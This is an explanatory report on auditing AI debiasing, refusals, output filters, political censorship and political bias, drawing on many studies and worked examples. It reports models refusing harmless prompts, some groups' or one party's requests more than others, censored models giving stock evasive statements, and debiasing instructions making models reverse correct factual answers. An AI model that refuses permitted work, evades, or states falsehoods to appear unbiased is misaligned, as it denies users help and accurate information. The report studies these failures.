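An auditor who asked only the second type of question would see accuracy rise from 80% to 95% and call the instruction a success. Most researchers have measured bias in a similar way. Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 earlier tests of fairness in language models and found that 32 are based on the idea that a fair model treats all groups alike.

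A test of ten models in late 2024 used new questions and two metrics, DiffAware and CtxtAware. Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o had scored between 0.95 and 1 on two popular fairness tests, but they rarely reached 0.75 on either of these metrics. Models with better general knowledge had higher CtxtAware scores, but not higher DiffAware scores.

The researchers then tested four debiasing instructions from earlier research in the prompts of three of the larger models. One instruction told the model that it was illegal to take any protected characteristic into account. DiffAware fell in nearly every case, much more on the normative questions than on the descriptive ones. On a descriptive question, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would answer, after the instruction, that neither men nor women were. The asylum questions were an exception, and the researchers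 suspect that the instruction made models more willing to accept one group's claim than to reject both.

The reversed answers are the clearest case in this literature of debiasing that makes outputs less accurate, because the target is an official statistic, the model's original answers were correct, and only the instruction changed. The result is fairly narrow, though. A user who says that sex is legally off limits and then asks about sex gives the model contradictory instructions, and a developer could write a more careful one. The experiment also doesn't show that training a model to be less biased has the same effect.

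The larger drops in score on the normative questions should be read differently, because the answer key for those questions includes value judgments. One is that repeating a stereotype about a group is more harmful than making the same claim about a group with no such stereotype. Someone who rejects that judgment could see the lower score as an improvement. Wang and colleagues accept this and advise against averaging across the eight sets.

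### Missing ability or a shortcut?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* that models with low DiffAware scores can often recognise relevant differences between groups, but fall back on the easier rule of treating everyone the same.

To test this, they divided the task into two steps. The model first decides whether the situation calls for equal or different treatment, then answers the question based on that decision. They tried this with ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, on the four normative sets. The two-step method had the highest DiffAware score in 28 of the 40 combinations. It nearly always beat a prompt that merely defined the two principles, so the gain didn't come just from telling the model that differences can matter. A prompt with two worked examples from the same set of questions came closer to matching it, and did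 especially well with the largest models.

If changing the prompt can produce the right answers, the models can't have lacked the ability entirely. But the count of 28 is based only on DiffAware, which would also rise if the first step made a model find differences everywhere. The researchers also found cases where correcting the model's first decision left its final answer no better or made it worse, so the shortcut can't be the whole explanation.

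For their second line of evidence, they looked inside the models for neurons whose activity changed when they replaced one first-step decision with the other, and then switched those neurons off. Switching off the neurons linked to different treatment lowered DiffAware by 17% on average, and switching off those linked to equal treatment lowered correct answers on questions that call for equal treatment by 35%. Switching off the same number of random neurons had much less effect. Models therefore seem to represent both principles. The equal-treatment neurons were disproportionately active when a model answered in one step.

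Zhang and colleagues left out the descriptive questions because a wrong answer might only mean that the model hadn't learned the fact. But the reversed answers that Wang and colleagues found avoid this ambiguity. A model that answers correctly until someone tells it to be unbiased had evidently learned the fact, so in those cases at least, a shortcut is the better explanation. An auditor can therefore ask the same factual question with and without a company's instructions to find errors that the instructions cause.

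### Side effects on general knowledge

Companies often answer worries about debiasing by showing that a model's score on a general test hasn't changed. *Fairness Mediator* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports this comparison for seven debiasing methods on four Llama chat models, using MMLU, a general test with about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects.

The average loss ranged from zero to 1.83 points, depending on the method. Fine-tuning on text in which the developer has swapped the groups, for example by exchanging male and female words, caused the largest loss. A method that adjusts word choice as the model writes caused a loss of 1.30 points. The researchers' own method, which adjusts the model's internal signals when they link a negative idea to a particular group, caused no loss.

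That method did reduce accuracy on questions about people. The researchers measured bias with a test called BBQ, in which a short passage describes two people from different groups. Only some passages contain the answer to the question. If a passage makes clear that the boy, not the girl, is good at maths, the right answer is "the boy", even though it fits a stereotype, but a debiased model sometimes answered "the girl". Xiao and colleagues blame such overcorrection for a 3.63% fall in accuracy with their method. Accuracy fell by 4.31% with fine-tuning on swapped text. Both methods also greatly reduced the bias scores, so a developer might still accept the loss of accuracy.

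Overcorrection can also happen when a method is based on an assumption about which way a model leans. On disability questions whose passage doesn't contain the answer, one Llama 2 model already leaned slightly against the stereotype, with a bias score of −1.69% (zero means no lean, and negative means against the stereotype). Two methods that rely on debiasing prompts moved the score to −9.25% and −12.44%, which are further from zero and so more biased by the test's definition.

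The unchanged MMLU score is therefore weak evidence that debiasing caused no errors about group differences. Suppose 1% of the questions in a general test concern such differences, and debiasing turns a quarter of those answers from right to wrong. The overall score falls by only a quarter of a percentage point, which most readers would take for noise. To find these errors, an auditor has to ask about groups directly and include questions whose correct answer fits a stereotype.

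A general test can also miss a loss of ability when the model scores close to chance before tuning. Jiang and colleagues report that their tuning had a negligible effect on general ability, and Qwen2.5 7B's MMLU score barely moved, from 26.91% to 26.87%. But guessing gives 25% on a test with four options, so the test as they ran it could hardly have shown a decline. Their mathematics test, where the score fell from 81.35% to 81.12%, is better evidence. On a test of following instructions, the score dropped further, from 67.62% to 65.23%.

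Debiasing can also severely damage a model. When Shrestha and Srinivasan tested an earlier method that evens out how much attention a model pays to male and female words, it removed nearly all of the measured bias from BERT but raised the model's error at predicting missing words from about 0.5 to 10.8. The method's creators had reported that performance on standard language tasks was maintained, so a developer who checked only those tasks could have missed the damage.

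### Hiring decisions

Decisions are harder to judge than descriptions, because there is often no record of the right decision. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions*, tested 29 models on 177 occupations that cover nearly half of US employment. They generated profiles of job candidates that listed measurable qualifications and explicitly stated gender, race and disability, then estimated how much weight each model gave to each fact.

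Among otherwise identical candidates, the post-trained models selected women 13% more often than men and Black candidates 8% more often than white ones. They selected disabled candidates 6% less often than others. Being a woman affected selection about as much as having an extra year of education.

The researchers compared ten pairs of models, each a base model and its post-trained version, to find out where these effects came from. The first two columns of the table are calculated from the changes they report for these pairs. The last column comes from earlier experiments in which researchers sent employers matched job applications and counted the positive replies.

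| Effect on a candidate's chances | Base models | Post-trained models | Human employers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being a woman | +3% | +13% | +4% |
| Being Black | +2% | +10% | −32% |
| Being disabled | −3% | −8% | −41% |

In the researchers' terms, post-training increased the advantage for women by 396%, the advantage for Black candidates by 413%, and the penalty for disability by 152%. It also increased the weight given to every qualification, by 235% to 352%. The base models had hardly responded to qualifications.

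A model that chooses almost at random will treat all groups nearly alike. Once post-training makes its choices less random, everything that influences them will count for more, so changes in demographic effects should be judged relative to changes in the effects of qualifications. The weights on qualifications became about 3.4 to 4.5 times as large. The advantages for women and Black candidates became about five times as large, so they grew by roughly 10% to 50% relative to qualifications. The disability penalty became 2.5 times as large, so it shrank relative to qualifications. This rough calculation suggests that much of the increase in demographic effects came from the models' choices becoming less random in general.

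Whether post-training corrected or distorted the decisions depends on the target, and the usual targets lead to different conclusions. If a model should choose on qualifications alone, post-training brought it closer to that target by making qualifications count, but also took it further away by making group membership count for more. If the model should offset discrimination by human employers, the change helps Black candidates but hurts disabled ones, and it adds to an advantage that women already had.

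An employer might instead want whoever will do the job best. Nobody can tell how well the models' choices meet that goal, because the candidates are invented and have no job performance to compare with. Wang, Shen and Thaler say that the models' inferences from group membership could be accurate or inaccurate, and they found some signs that the models draw such inferences. Post-trained models gave women, Black candidates and disabled candidates more credit for the same general skills, but penalised all three groups when a profile contained no work experience.

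The researchers also looked for the reason disabled candidates fared worse. In the safety portion of the post-training data for Olmo 3, the openly published model, 4.6% of the examples mention disability, compared with 5.8% for gender and 5.1% for race. Examples that advocate equality for disabled people were 34% rarer than those advocating gender equality and 40% rarer than those advocating racial equality. This shortage is a plausible explanation, but the researchers didn't retrain a model with more such examples to test it. The experiment stated each candidate's race and disability outright, which real applications seldom do, so the size of the effects in actual hiring could be quite different.

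### Which studies isolate the effect of an intervention?

Only some of these studies compare versions of a model that are identical except for the debiasing. The others compare models that differ in many ways.

| Study | Versions compared | What the result can be attributed to |
|---|---|---|
| Shrestha and Srinivasan; Jiang and colleagues | The same model before and after tuning towards a chosen split | That tuning |
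| Xiao and colleagues | The same model with and without each debiasing method | That method |
| Wang and colleagues, on factual and normative questions | The same model with and without a debiasing instruction | That instruction |
| Zhang and colleagues | The same model with one-step and two-step prompts | The prompt |
| Wang, Shen and Thaler, on hiring; Sivakumar and colleagues | A base model and its post-trained version | Post-training as a whole |
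| Van der Linden and colleagues; Chen and colleagues; Gupta and Brown | Finished models, with official statistics or with each other | No particular intervention |

The studies in the first four rows provide the strongest evidence about cause, but they test interventions that the researchers designed themselves or took from earlier papers, and most of the models are small and openly available. The hiring study is closer to commercial practice because companies did the post-training themselves. But that training served many purposes, most of them unrelated to bias, and the study can't separate their effects.

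The last row contains most of the evidence about products people use. Van der Linden and colleagues think that Gemini's female engineers reflect deliberate tuning for diversity, and Chen and colleagues suspect that similar tuning explains the women in their stories. They may well be right, but to check, someone would need a copy of the same model without the tuning, which only the developer has.

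## How can refusals and output filters be judged?

Some interventions withhold answers instead of changing them. In a refusal, the model itself replies that it won't answer, usually because developers trained it to. An output filter blocks an answer after the model has written it. The user gets no answer in either case, so an auditor who scores only the answers users see will miss the ones that were withheld.

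### What a filter does to the answers

Unlike fine-tuning, a filter leaves the model's probabilities alone and only removes some of its answers. Let p(y) be the probability that the model writes answer y, and a(y) the chance that y passes the filter. Among the answers that users see, the share of y is then

p′(y) = p(y)a(y) / Σ p(y)a(y)

where the sum runs over all possible answers and equals the share of requests that get any answer. Suppose a chatbot gives a true account of a protest 60% of the time and a false one 40% of the time, and a filter passes 10% of the true accounts and 90% of the false ones. Only 42% of requests then get an answer (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9), and just 14% of the accounts that users see are true, although the model is the same as before.

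If every answer y to a question has the same chance a(y) of passing, a(y) cancels and the mix of visible answers stays the same. A filter that screens questions before they reach the model works this way, since it changes which questions get answers but not the answers themselves.

Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues observed both kinds of filter in five Chinese chatbots (*Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, 2026). In March 2025 they asked each chatbot 80 sensitive questions in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese, five times each. They recorded the data that reached the browser as well as the text on the screen. When asked who leads China, Alibaba's Qwen named Xi Jinping, and a filter then replaced the answer with an error message.

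The filters on questions were almost perfectly consistent across runs, but the filters on answers varied. The researchers found that output filters blocked answers to 349 queries at least once, but blocked only 29 of those in all five runs. A model words its answer differently each time, and some wordings pass, so an auditor who asks only once can miss an output filter.

### Accuracy and coverage

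Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions and 80 of its answers are true. A filter then blocks 10 of the false answers and 8 of the true ones. Of the 82 answers left, 72 are true, so accuracy rises from 80% to about 88%, but 18 questions now have no answer. The table shows what happens if all 8 blocked true answers concern one subject, on which the chatbot had answered all 10 questions correctly.

| | Questions | True answers before the filter | True answers shown | False answers shown | Accuracy of shown answers | Share of questions answered |
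|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one subject | 10 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 100% | 20% |
| Everything else | 90 | 70 | 70 | 10 | 87.5% | 89% |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 72 | 10 | 88% | 82% |

All the answers on that subject were correct, and the filter removed four fifths of them. The accuracy of the shown answers is still 100%, so even a breakdown of accuracy by subject would miss the problem. The auditor also needs the last column, which researchers call coverage, for each subject.

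Research on when a system should decline to answer is older than language models. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to a 1970 paper by Chow on trading errors against the cost of declining. If a system gives C true answers and E false ones to N questions, then

coverage = (C + E) / N

selective risk = E / (C + E)

A system that never answers makes no errors, but its selective risk is undefined, not zero. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) also combines true and false answers in a single score:

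utility = ((1 − τ)C − τE) / N

where τ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how heavily false answers count. The filter in the example avoids 10 false answers and loses 8 true ones, so it raises the overall utility if 10τ is more than 8(1 − τ), which means a τ above 0.44. Put differently, the filter is worth having if a false answer does more than 80% as much harm as a true answer does good. On the one subject, though, the filter removed only true answers, and no value of τ makes that an improvement.

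### Risk–coverage curves

Many filters give each answer a confidence score and block the answers below a cut-off. Raising the cut-off blocks more answers, and if the scores are informative, the first answers blocked are mostly false. Plotting selective risk against coverage for every cut-off gives a risk–coverage curve. A filter that blocked answers at random would have a roughly flat curve. In the example, random blocking at 82% coverage would leave the risk at about 20%. A perfect filter would block 18 false answers and reduce the risk to 2%, while the actual filter reduces it to 12%.

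*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) explains that researchers often summarise the whole curve by the area under it. A smaller area is better. An auditor who has only one point for a system should compare that system with others at the same coverage, as *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) does. Otherwise a cautious system can look more accurate just because it skips the hard questions.

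The choice of confidence score can matter a lot. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared two scores for a small Qwen model on science questions. One averaged the probabilities of the words in the answer, and the other came from asking the model to check its own answer. At 80% coverage, switching from the first score to the second cut the share of wrong answers from 36.9% to 27.1%. With wrong answers capped at 10%, the switch raised coverage from about 1% to 46%. The gain was smaller on a test of common misconceptions, where the share of wrong answers at 80% coverage fell from 44.4% to 39.5%.

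These curves suit filters that are meant to block errors. A safety filter blocks some true answers on purpose, because accurate instructions for making a poison are more dangerous than wrong ones. An auditor has to judge it by how many dangerous requests and how many harmless ones it blocks.

### A filter aimed at a few subjects

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added filters that passed questions on some topics to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The company said the filters would sometimes catch harmless requests but triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests AI models, recorded a switch to the older model in about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions. Both figures can be right, because its tests contain more science than most people's conversations.

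*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that another testing company, Vals AI, scored the model in two ways. When the older model's answers counted, Fable 5 scored 75.14% on the company's overall index and 93.18% on a set of graduate-level science questions. When every filtered question counted as a failure, the overall score fell only to 74.92%, but the science score fell to 55.56%. As in the invented example, the filter hardly changed the average but blocked a large share of the questions in one subject.

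Which of the two scores is more useful depends on how people access the model. In Anthropic's apps, the older model answered the filtered questions, so users got somewhat worse answers. Through the interface for software developers, users got no answer unless the developer had set up the fallback to the older model.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) says the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, because the misuse of biology could be catastrophic. A retrained filter then cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. The company says the new filter still generally catches harmful requests, but gives no figure. An auditor would need one, since a developer can also cut fallbacks by blocking fewer harmful requests.

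### Needless refusals

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measures how often each of 21 openly available models refused harmless prompts and how often it gave harmful answers to toxic ones. The table shows the results for four of the models on a test whose harmless prompts superficially resemble dangerous ones.

| Model | Refused harmless prompts | Gave harmful answers to toxic prompts |
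|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek R1 7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across all 21 models, the correlation between the two rates was −0.03, which is practically zero. A developer therefore can't defend needless refusals simply by arguing that safety requires them. Airavata, an Indian model, refused more harmless prompts than any other model and still often gave harmful answers, while Qwen did well on both measures. The refusal figures are more reliable than the harm figures, because the AI models that graded the answers agreed closely about refusals but often disagreed about harm.

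Most of these models are small and fairly old. *Section 8*, an outside summary of Anthropic's tests, gives much lower rates of needless refusal for newer commercial models, with 0.71% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.06% for Claude Mythos Preview. These figures count only the model's own refusals, so a company could report a rate near zero while a separate filter blocked a whole subject.

### Filters that flag some groups more often

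Needless refusals are more common for some subjects than others. In one of Hasan and Biswas's tests, Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5% of those that mentioned Latinos. An older Llama model refused to respond to a person who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, citing the risk of discrimination.

A gap like this can arise because a system reacts to the group, or because the test contains different sentences about different groups. Researchers separate these causes by keeping one fixed and varying the other. *Not Safe for All* (2026) translated prompts for image generators from standard American English into other dialects without changing their meaning. One filter wrongly flagged 15.6% of the harmless prompts in the standard version, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English. Its rate hardly changed for Indian English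 and fell for Jamaican English. Another filter missed more of the toxic prompts when they were in dialect. An auditor therefore can't assume that a filter is harsher on every dialect, or that a result for one filter applies to another.

*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) kept the sentences fixed and changed the group they referred to. Before this change, one model appeared to flag 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people as hateful, and at most 3.6% for any other group. But 8 of its 13 mistakes involved slurs that Black speakers use among themselves, and the test contained such sentences for only some groups. With identical wording, the gaps in wrongly flagged statements shrank towards zero, while the gaps in missed hate speech remained. The 8 mistakes still do harm because people who talk this way have their posts blocked, but a developer should fix how the model handles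 those words, since the group's name doesn't trigger the mistakes.

Biased training labels also cause unequal flagging. The 2026 review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* describes a 2019 study in which models trained on popular hate speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive. When the researchers told human annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in, the annotators called it offensive less often.

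A simple list of banned words can also protect groups unequally. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025) tested the streaming site Twitch and found that a first stage of word matching accounted for 37.4% of the anti-Black hate speech the site's system caught, largely because one slur is so common. The share was 6.1% for hate speech against Jews and 8.6% for hate speech against Muslims.

Filters also differ in what their makers want them to catch. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) ran three safety filters on about 257,000 sentences that had passed all the filters developers use to clean training text. Meta's Llama Guard flagged sentences mostly for intellectual property or privacy. "Politically sensitive topics" accounted for 22.8% of the flags from Alibaba's Qwen3Guard.

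### Political censorship and the historical record

Political censorship is easier to judge than most filtering, because the withheld facts are often on record. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, generally 100 times each. They took the topics from events the government had censored on social media, from Human Rights Watch reports and from Wikipedia pages China had blocked.

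When the questions were in Chinese, refusal rates ranged from 10% to 60% for the Chinese models and stayed below 3% for the American ones. Pan and Xu also checked whether the answers contained the key facts. An answer about Gao Yu, for instance, had to state that she is a journalist who was arrested. By this test, about 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models they scored. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

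BaiChuan, the model that refused most often, was completely inaccurate only about 8% of the time. An auditor who looked only at accuracy would have rated it the same as the American models, even though it was the most heavily censored.

The Chinese models might refuse more often because they know less about these topics, or because their developers trained them on censored text. Pan and Xu found that the gap in refusals was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions, and that even in English, the Chinese models refused far more often than the American ones. These results count against both explanations, though either could still play a part. A comparison between different companies' models also can't prove that Chinese regulation caused the refusals.

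*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) provides stronger evidence by changing one detail of a request while keeping the model the same. Chinese models were much more likely to refuse a political request about China than an otherwise identical one about a foreign or fictional country, so general caution about politics can't be the whole explanation. Refusals also depended more on whether a request could help people organise than on whether it criticised the government. The models resisted even requests about peaceful rallies supporting the government.

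Counting refusals can badly understate censorship. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) collected 10,030 prompts that DeepSeek's R1 model censored and that three other models had not flagged as harmful. R1 gave a stock statement favourable to China in 97.3% of these cases and openly refused in only 2.7%. An auditor measuring coverage should therefore count an evasive reply as no answer.

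Omission is harder to spot than a stock statement. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) checked what 14 models wrote about political figures for both refusals and missing key facts. They found some censorship in models from Western countries, China and Russia, mostly suited to each provider's home audience. A model typically either refused or left facts out, not both, so a test for only one would make some models look much more open than they are.

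### R1 1776, a change meant to restore accuracy

In 2025 the search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek R1 that it had trained further to answer censored questions. According to Perplexity's *R1 1776*, the model provides "unbiased, accurate, and factual information". The company tested it on more than 1,000 examples in several languages, with human annotators and AI judges measuring how likely it was to evade a question or give a sanitised answer. Because the test measures only whether a model answers fully, a model that gave full but wrong answers to every question could pass.

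Independent results support the claim about coverage. Naseh and colleagues gave R1 1776 all 10,030 prompts that the original model had censored, and it censored none of them.

The claim about accuracy had less support. For 600 of the prompts, Naseh and colleagues compared R1 1776's answers with those the original R1 gave after the researchers bypassed its censorship. Two OpenAI models judged which answer was more accurate. One rated the original R1's answer more accurate in 62.5% of cases and the other in 58.2%. In one answer, R1 1776 described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests and a co-author of the manifesto Charter 08. The judge model rejected both statements.

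Whether Perplexity's training was a correction depends partly on the baseline. The original R1 answered most of these prompts with a stock statement, and an informative answer with some mistakes is probably closer to the facts than that. But the extra training may have made the answers less accurate than what R1 could have written without the censorship. The evidence for this is moderate at best, because AI models chose between two answers, and both might have been right or both wrong. Checking each answer for key facts, as Pan and Xu did, would be a better test.

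The result also depended on which copy of the model people used. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) examined full-precision and quantised copies of a smaller version of R1 1776. The quantised copy refused ten groups of topics sensitive for the Chinese Communist Party, while the full-precision copy refused none of them. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's service had been running the quantised copy, although the company had tested the full-precision one during development. Perplexity had fixed the problem by April 8, 2025.

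## What can be measured when there is no agreed correct answer?

An auditor can check whether a chatbot left out Gao Yu's arrest, because the arrest is on record, but no record shows whether a city should cap rents. Part of that question is factual, such as how many homes builders put up after other cities capped rents. The rest concerns values, such as how much weight to give today's tenants against people who will need a home later. Two people can agree on every fact and still disagree about the cap, so neither "yes" nor "no" can be marked correct, and accuracy and calibration scores don't apply. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation compare chatbots with search engines on this point, since nobody can say whether a ranking of search results is "accurate".

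An auditor can still test how a model handles questions with no agreed correct answer. The model may help one side more than the other, apply a stricter standard of evidence to one side, or describe one side's case in terms its supporters would reject. It may also get facts wrong. Only the factual errors are failures of accuracy. The other problems are judged by a norm of fair treatment, so a change can correct them by that norm without making any statement more accurate.

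### Separating preferences from standards of evidence

David Rozado, who studies political bias in AI, and Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for research on forecasting, built a framework on this distinction in *Assessing Political Bias in AI Systems* (2026). Their earlier proposal on the funding site Manifund, *An Integrative Framework for Auditing Political Preferences and Truth-Seeking in AI Systems*, describes the framework's steps.

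The auditor first measures viewpoint preference (VP), which is how far a model favours some politicians, institutions or opinions, whether or not the facts justify it. One way is to compare how positively the model describes senators of each party. Rozado and Tetlock consider this the least conclusive kind of evidence, because one party's senators may have behaved worse.

The auditor then measures epistemic integrity (EI), or how well the model handles evidence. Turnabout tests check whether the model applies the same standard to matched cases that differ only in their political cue. For example, the model might judge two studies with the same design, one with a result that pleases the left and the other with a result that pleases the right. Other tests check whether the model can present each side's arguments without caricature, and whether it recalls facts correctly and makes calibrated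 forecasts whichever side the facts favour.

The proposal combines the two measures into a score for ideological bias:

IB = VP × (1 − EI)

Suppose VP and EI both run from 0 to 1. A model with a VP of 0.6 and an EI of 0.9 has a bias of 0.06, while one with a VP of 0.2 and an EI of 0.5 has a bias of 0.10. The first model has a preference three times as strong but a lower bias, because it handles evidence better.

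This makes sense for disputes that evidence can settle but works badly for disputes about values. A model with perfect epistemic integrity would score zero even if it told every user to vote for the same party. The formula also requires EI to be a single quantity, which it may not be. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a report posted on an online forum, divides truth-seeking into seven aspects and finds very limited transfer between them. A model could get a high EI through good forecasts while holding the two sides to different standards, so the separate scores are more informative than the product.

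In a 2026 update on Manifund, Rozado reports turnabout tests on thirty models. When the political cue was the politics of the person who produced nonpolitical work, such as a mathematical proof, computer code or a CV, the models favoured left-leaning people only modestly on average, and more capable models did so less. When the evidence itself was political, such as a policy outcome that favoured one side, the models leaned further left, and more capable models leaned no less. Telling models to ignore irrelevant political cues reduced the lean but didn't remove it. Rozado planned to give people the same tasks next, which would show whether the models are more biased than their users.

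The user's politics can also be a cue that changes a chatbot's answers. *AI Pandering* describes experiments in which AI-simulated users hinted at their politics without stating them. The chatbots expressed different levels of confidence in identical facts depending on which ideology they inferred. Any side would consider this a failure, and an auditor can detect it without deciding who is right about immigration or vaccines.

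### The developers' own tests

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics. The wording of the five ranges from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 thinking, one of OpenAI's own models, graded each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1. It checked for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, stating political opinions as the tested model's own, covering only one side where several are legitimate, and refusing without good reason.

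The older models' worst scores were 0.138 (o3) and 0.107 (GPT-4o), and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Answers to charged liberal questions were the least objective. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above zero, so the scale is better for comparing models than for declaring one unbiased.

OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in real use show signs of political bias, but that is a share of all responses, including recipes and computer code. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) found that 5.75% of American conversations in the Claude app touch on politics, policy or social issues, and 0.51% concern elections or voting. If 5.75% of ChatGPT's responses were political, up to one in 575 of those could be biased under OpenAI's estimate, or up to one in 51 if only 0.51% were political.

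Edwards (2025) observes in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* that none of the five faults concerns accuracy. An update that removed a true but inconvenient fact from an answer could therefore improve the answer's score.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses paired prompts, which make the same request from opposing political positions. The test has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, with tasks ranging from persuasive essays to jokes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each pair as even-handed if the two answers were similarly helpful, detailed and well supported. It also recorded refusals and whether the answers acknowledged opposing views.

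Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97% of pairs, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%. Anthropic ran its own models with their usual instructions, which ask for balance, and ran GPT-5 without any. The company says such instructions can make a substantial difference, so GPT-5's lower score may not reflect what ChatGPT users see. The models compared differently on the other measures. For example, Llama 4 acknowledged opposing views almost as often as Grok 4 (31% against 34%), despite being far less even-handed.

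Newer Claude models have done better on these measures. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 acknowledged opposing views much more often than Opus 4.7, and its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 describes that model as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5. In October 2026 the company reported a score of 99% for three models, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) from The Stochastic Parrot, a site run largely by AI. The site could not find the number of pairs, the grader or the margin of error behind that score.

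The site also ran 36 pairs of its own. Graders from other companies judged two of the Claude models even-handed on 34 to 36 of them, which is consistent with true rates anywhere from 82% to 100%. The site found a clearer asymmetry in OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. It asked the model ten times for each version of a political email to a neighbour, and the model declined the Republican version seven times and the Democratic version once. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in fifty, but this result covers only a single request.

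### An example: two essays about a rent cap

Suppose an auditor asks a model for a 500-word persuasive essay in favour of a rent cap, and then for one against it. Suppose also that seven of the ten sound studies of earlier caps found that construction fell.

| | Essay for the cap | Essay against the cap | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 510 words | 220 words | Unequal treatment |
| Opening | Starts with the argument | Starts by calling the view heartless | Unequal treatment |
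| Studies cited in support | 2 | 5 | May reflect the evidence |
| Unrequested warning that most studies disagree | Yes | No | May reflect the evidence |
| False statements | None | 2 | Errors, whatever the cause |

The research on rents doesn't explain why one user got an insult or fewer than half the words requested. It could explain a difference in the number of studies cited, because an honest writer would find more of them for the second essay. The warning may reflect the balance of evidence, or the model may attach warnings to whatever the left proposes.

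The auditor can supply the studies with the request, then repeat the request with the studies' findings reversed. Each figure is the share of essays that carry a warning.

| | Studies count against the cap | Studies favour the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Essay for the cap | 80% | 40% |
| Essay against the cap | 20% | 60% |
| Gap (for minus against) | +60 points | −20 points |

A model that responded only to the evidence would have gaps of +60 and −60, while one that responded only to the side would have the same gap in both columns. Here the two gaps average +20 points, which is the part due to the side. The other 40 points of the original gap are due to the evidence, so a third of that gap was unjustified. This calculation assumes that the reversed studies are as convincing as the originals. If the model learned about real rent caps in training, it may reasonably give less weight to invented findings,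 so a policy with little real research behind it makes a better test.

An auditor who can't change the evidence can instead vary users' stated preferences and their prior beliefs separately. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) shows in a theoretical model that this can also reveal how far an AI's advice responds to the truth.

An auditor needs to check for false statements one claim at a time. If 10% of the factual claims are wrong in essays for one side and 30% in essays for the other, the auditor needs about 59 claims from each side to detect the difference reliably, by the rule of 2.8 standard errors, and more if claims in the same essay share mistakes. Checking claims can also show when a developer has equalised two essays by making the better one worse, which measuring symmetry can't. This is a risk for methods that train models to treat opposing sides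 alike, such as the one in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026).

### How slanted do people think the answers are?

Auditors can also ask readers whether a model's answers seem slanted. Harrison (2025) describes a study by Andrew Hall of Stanford's business school and two coauthors, in which about 10,000 Americans made 180,000 assessments of models' answers on contentious topics. They rated nearly all the models as leaning left, and both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant. When the researchers told models to be more neutral, people saw less slant and were, on average, more interested in using them.

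Because the parties agree, the result is hard to dismiss as partisan complaint. But the participants judged how the answers came across, not whether they were true, and an accurate summary of evidence that mostly favors one side can look slanted to everyone.

People can also perceive a slant in a model that treats both sides equally. *AI's Political Architecture*, by one of the study's authors, reports that people placed Elon Musk's Grok among the most left-leaning models, while a version of Grok scored 96% on Anthropic's test. Differences between versions may explain some of this gap, but a model can also write equally good essays for both sides on request and still lean one way when a user asks what to think.

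*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, turns such ratings into a target called maximum equal approval. Researchers ask people on each side whether an answer fairly represents their view, then choose the answer whose lowest approval from any side is highest. If one answer satisfies 90% of the left and 40% of the right, and another satisfies 65% and 60%, the second is better. This directly measures how fairly an answer states opposing views, though people may prefer a flattering account of their position to an accurate one.

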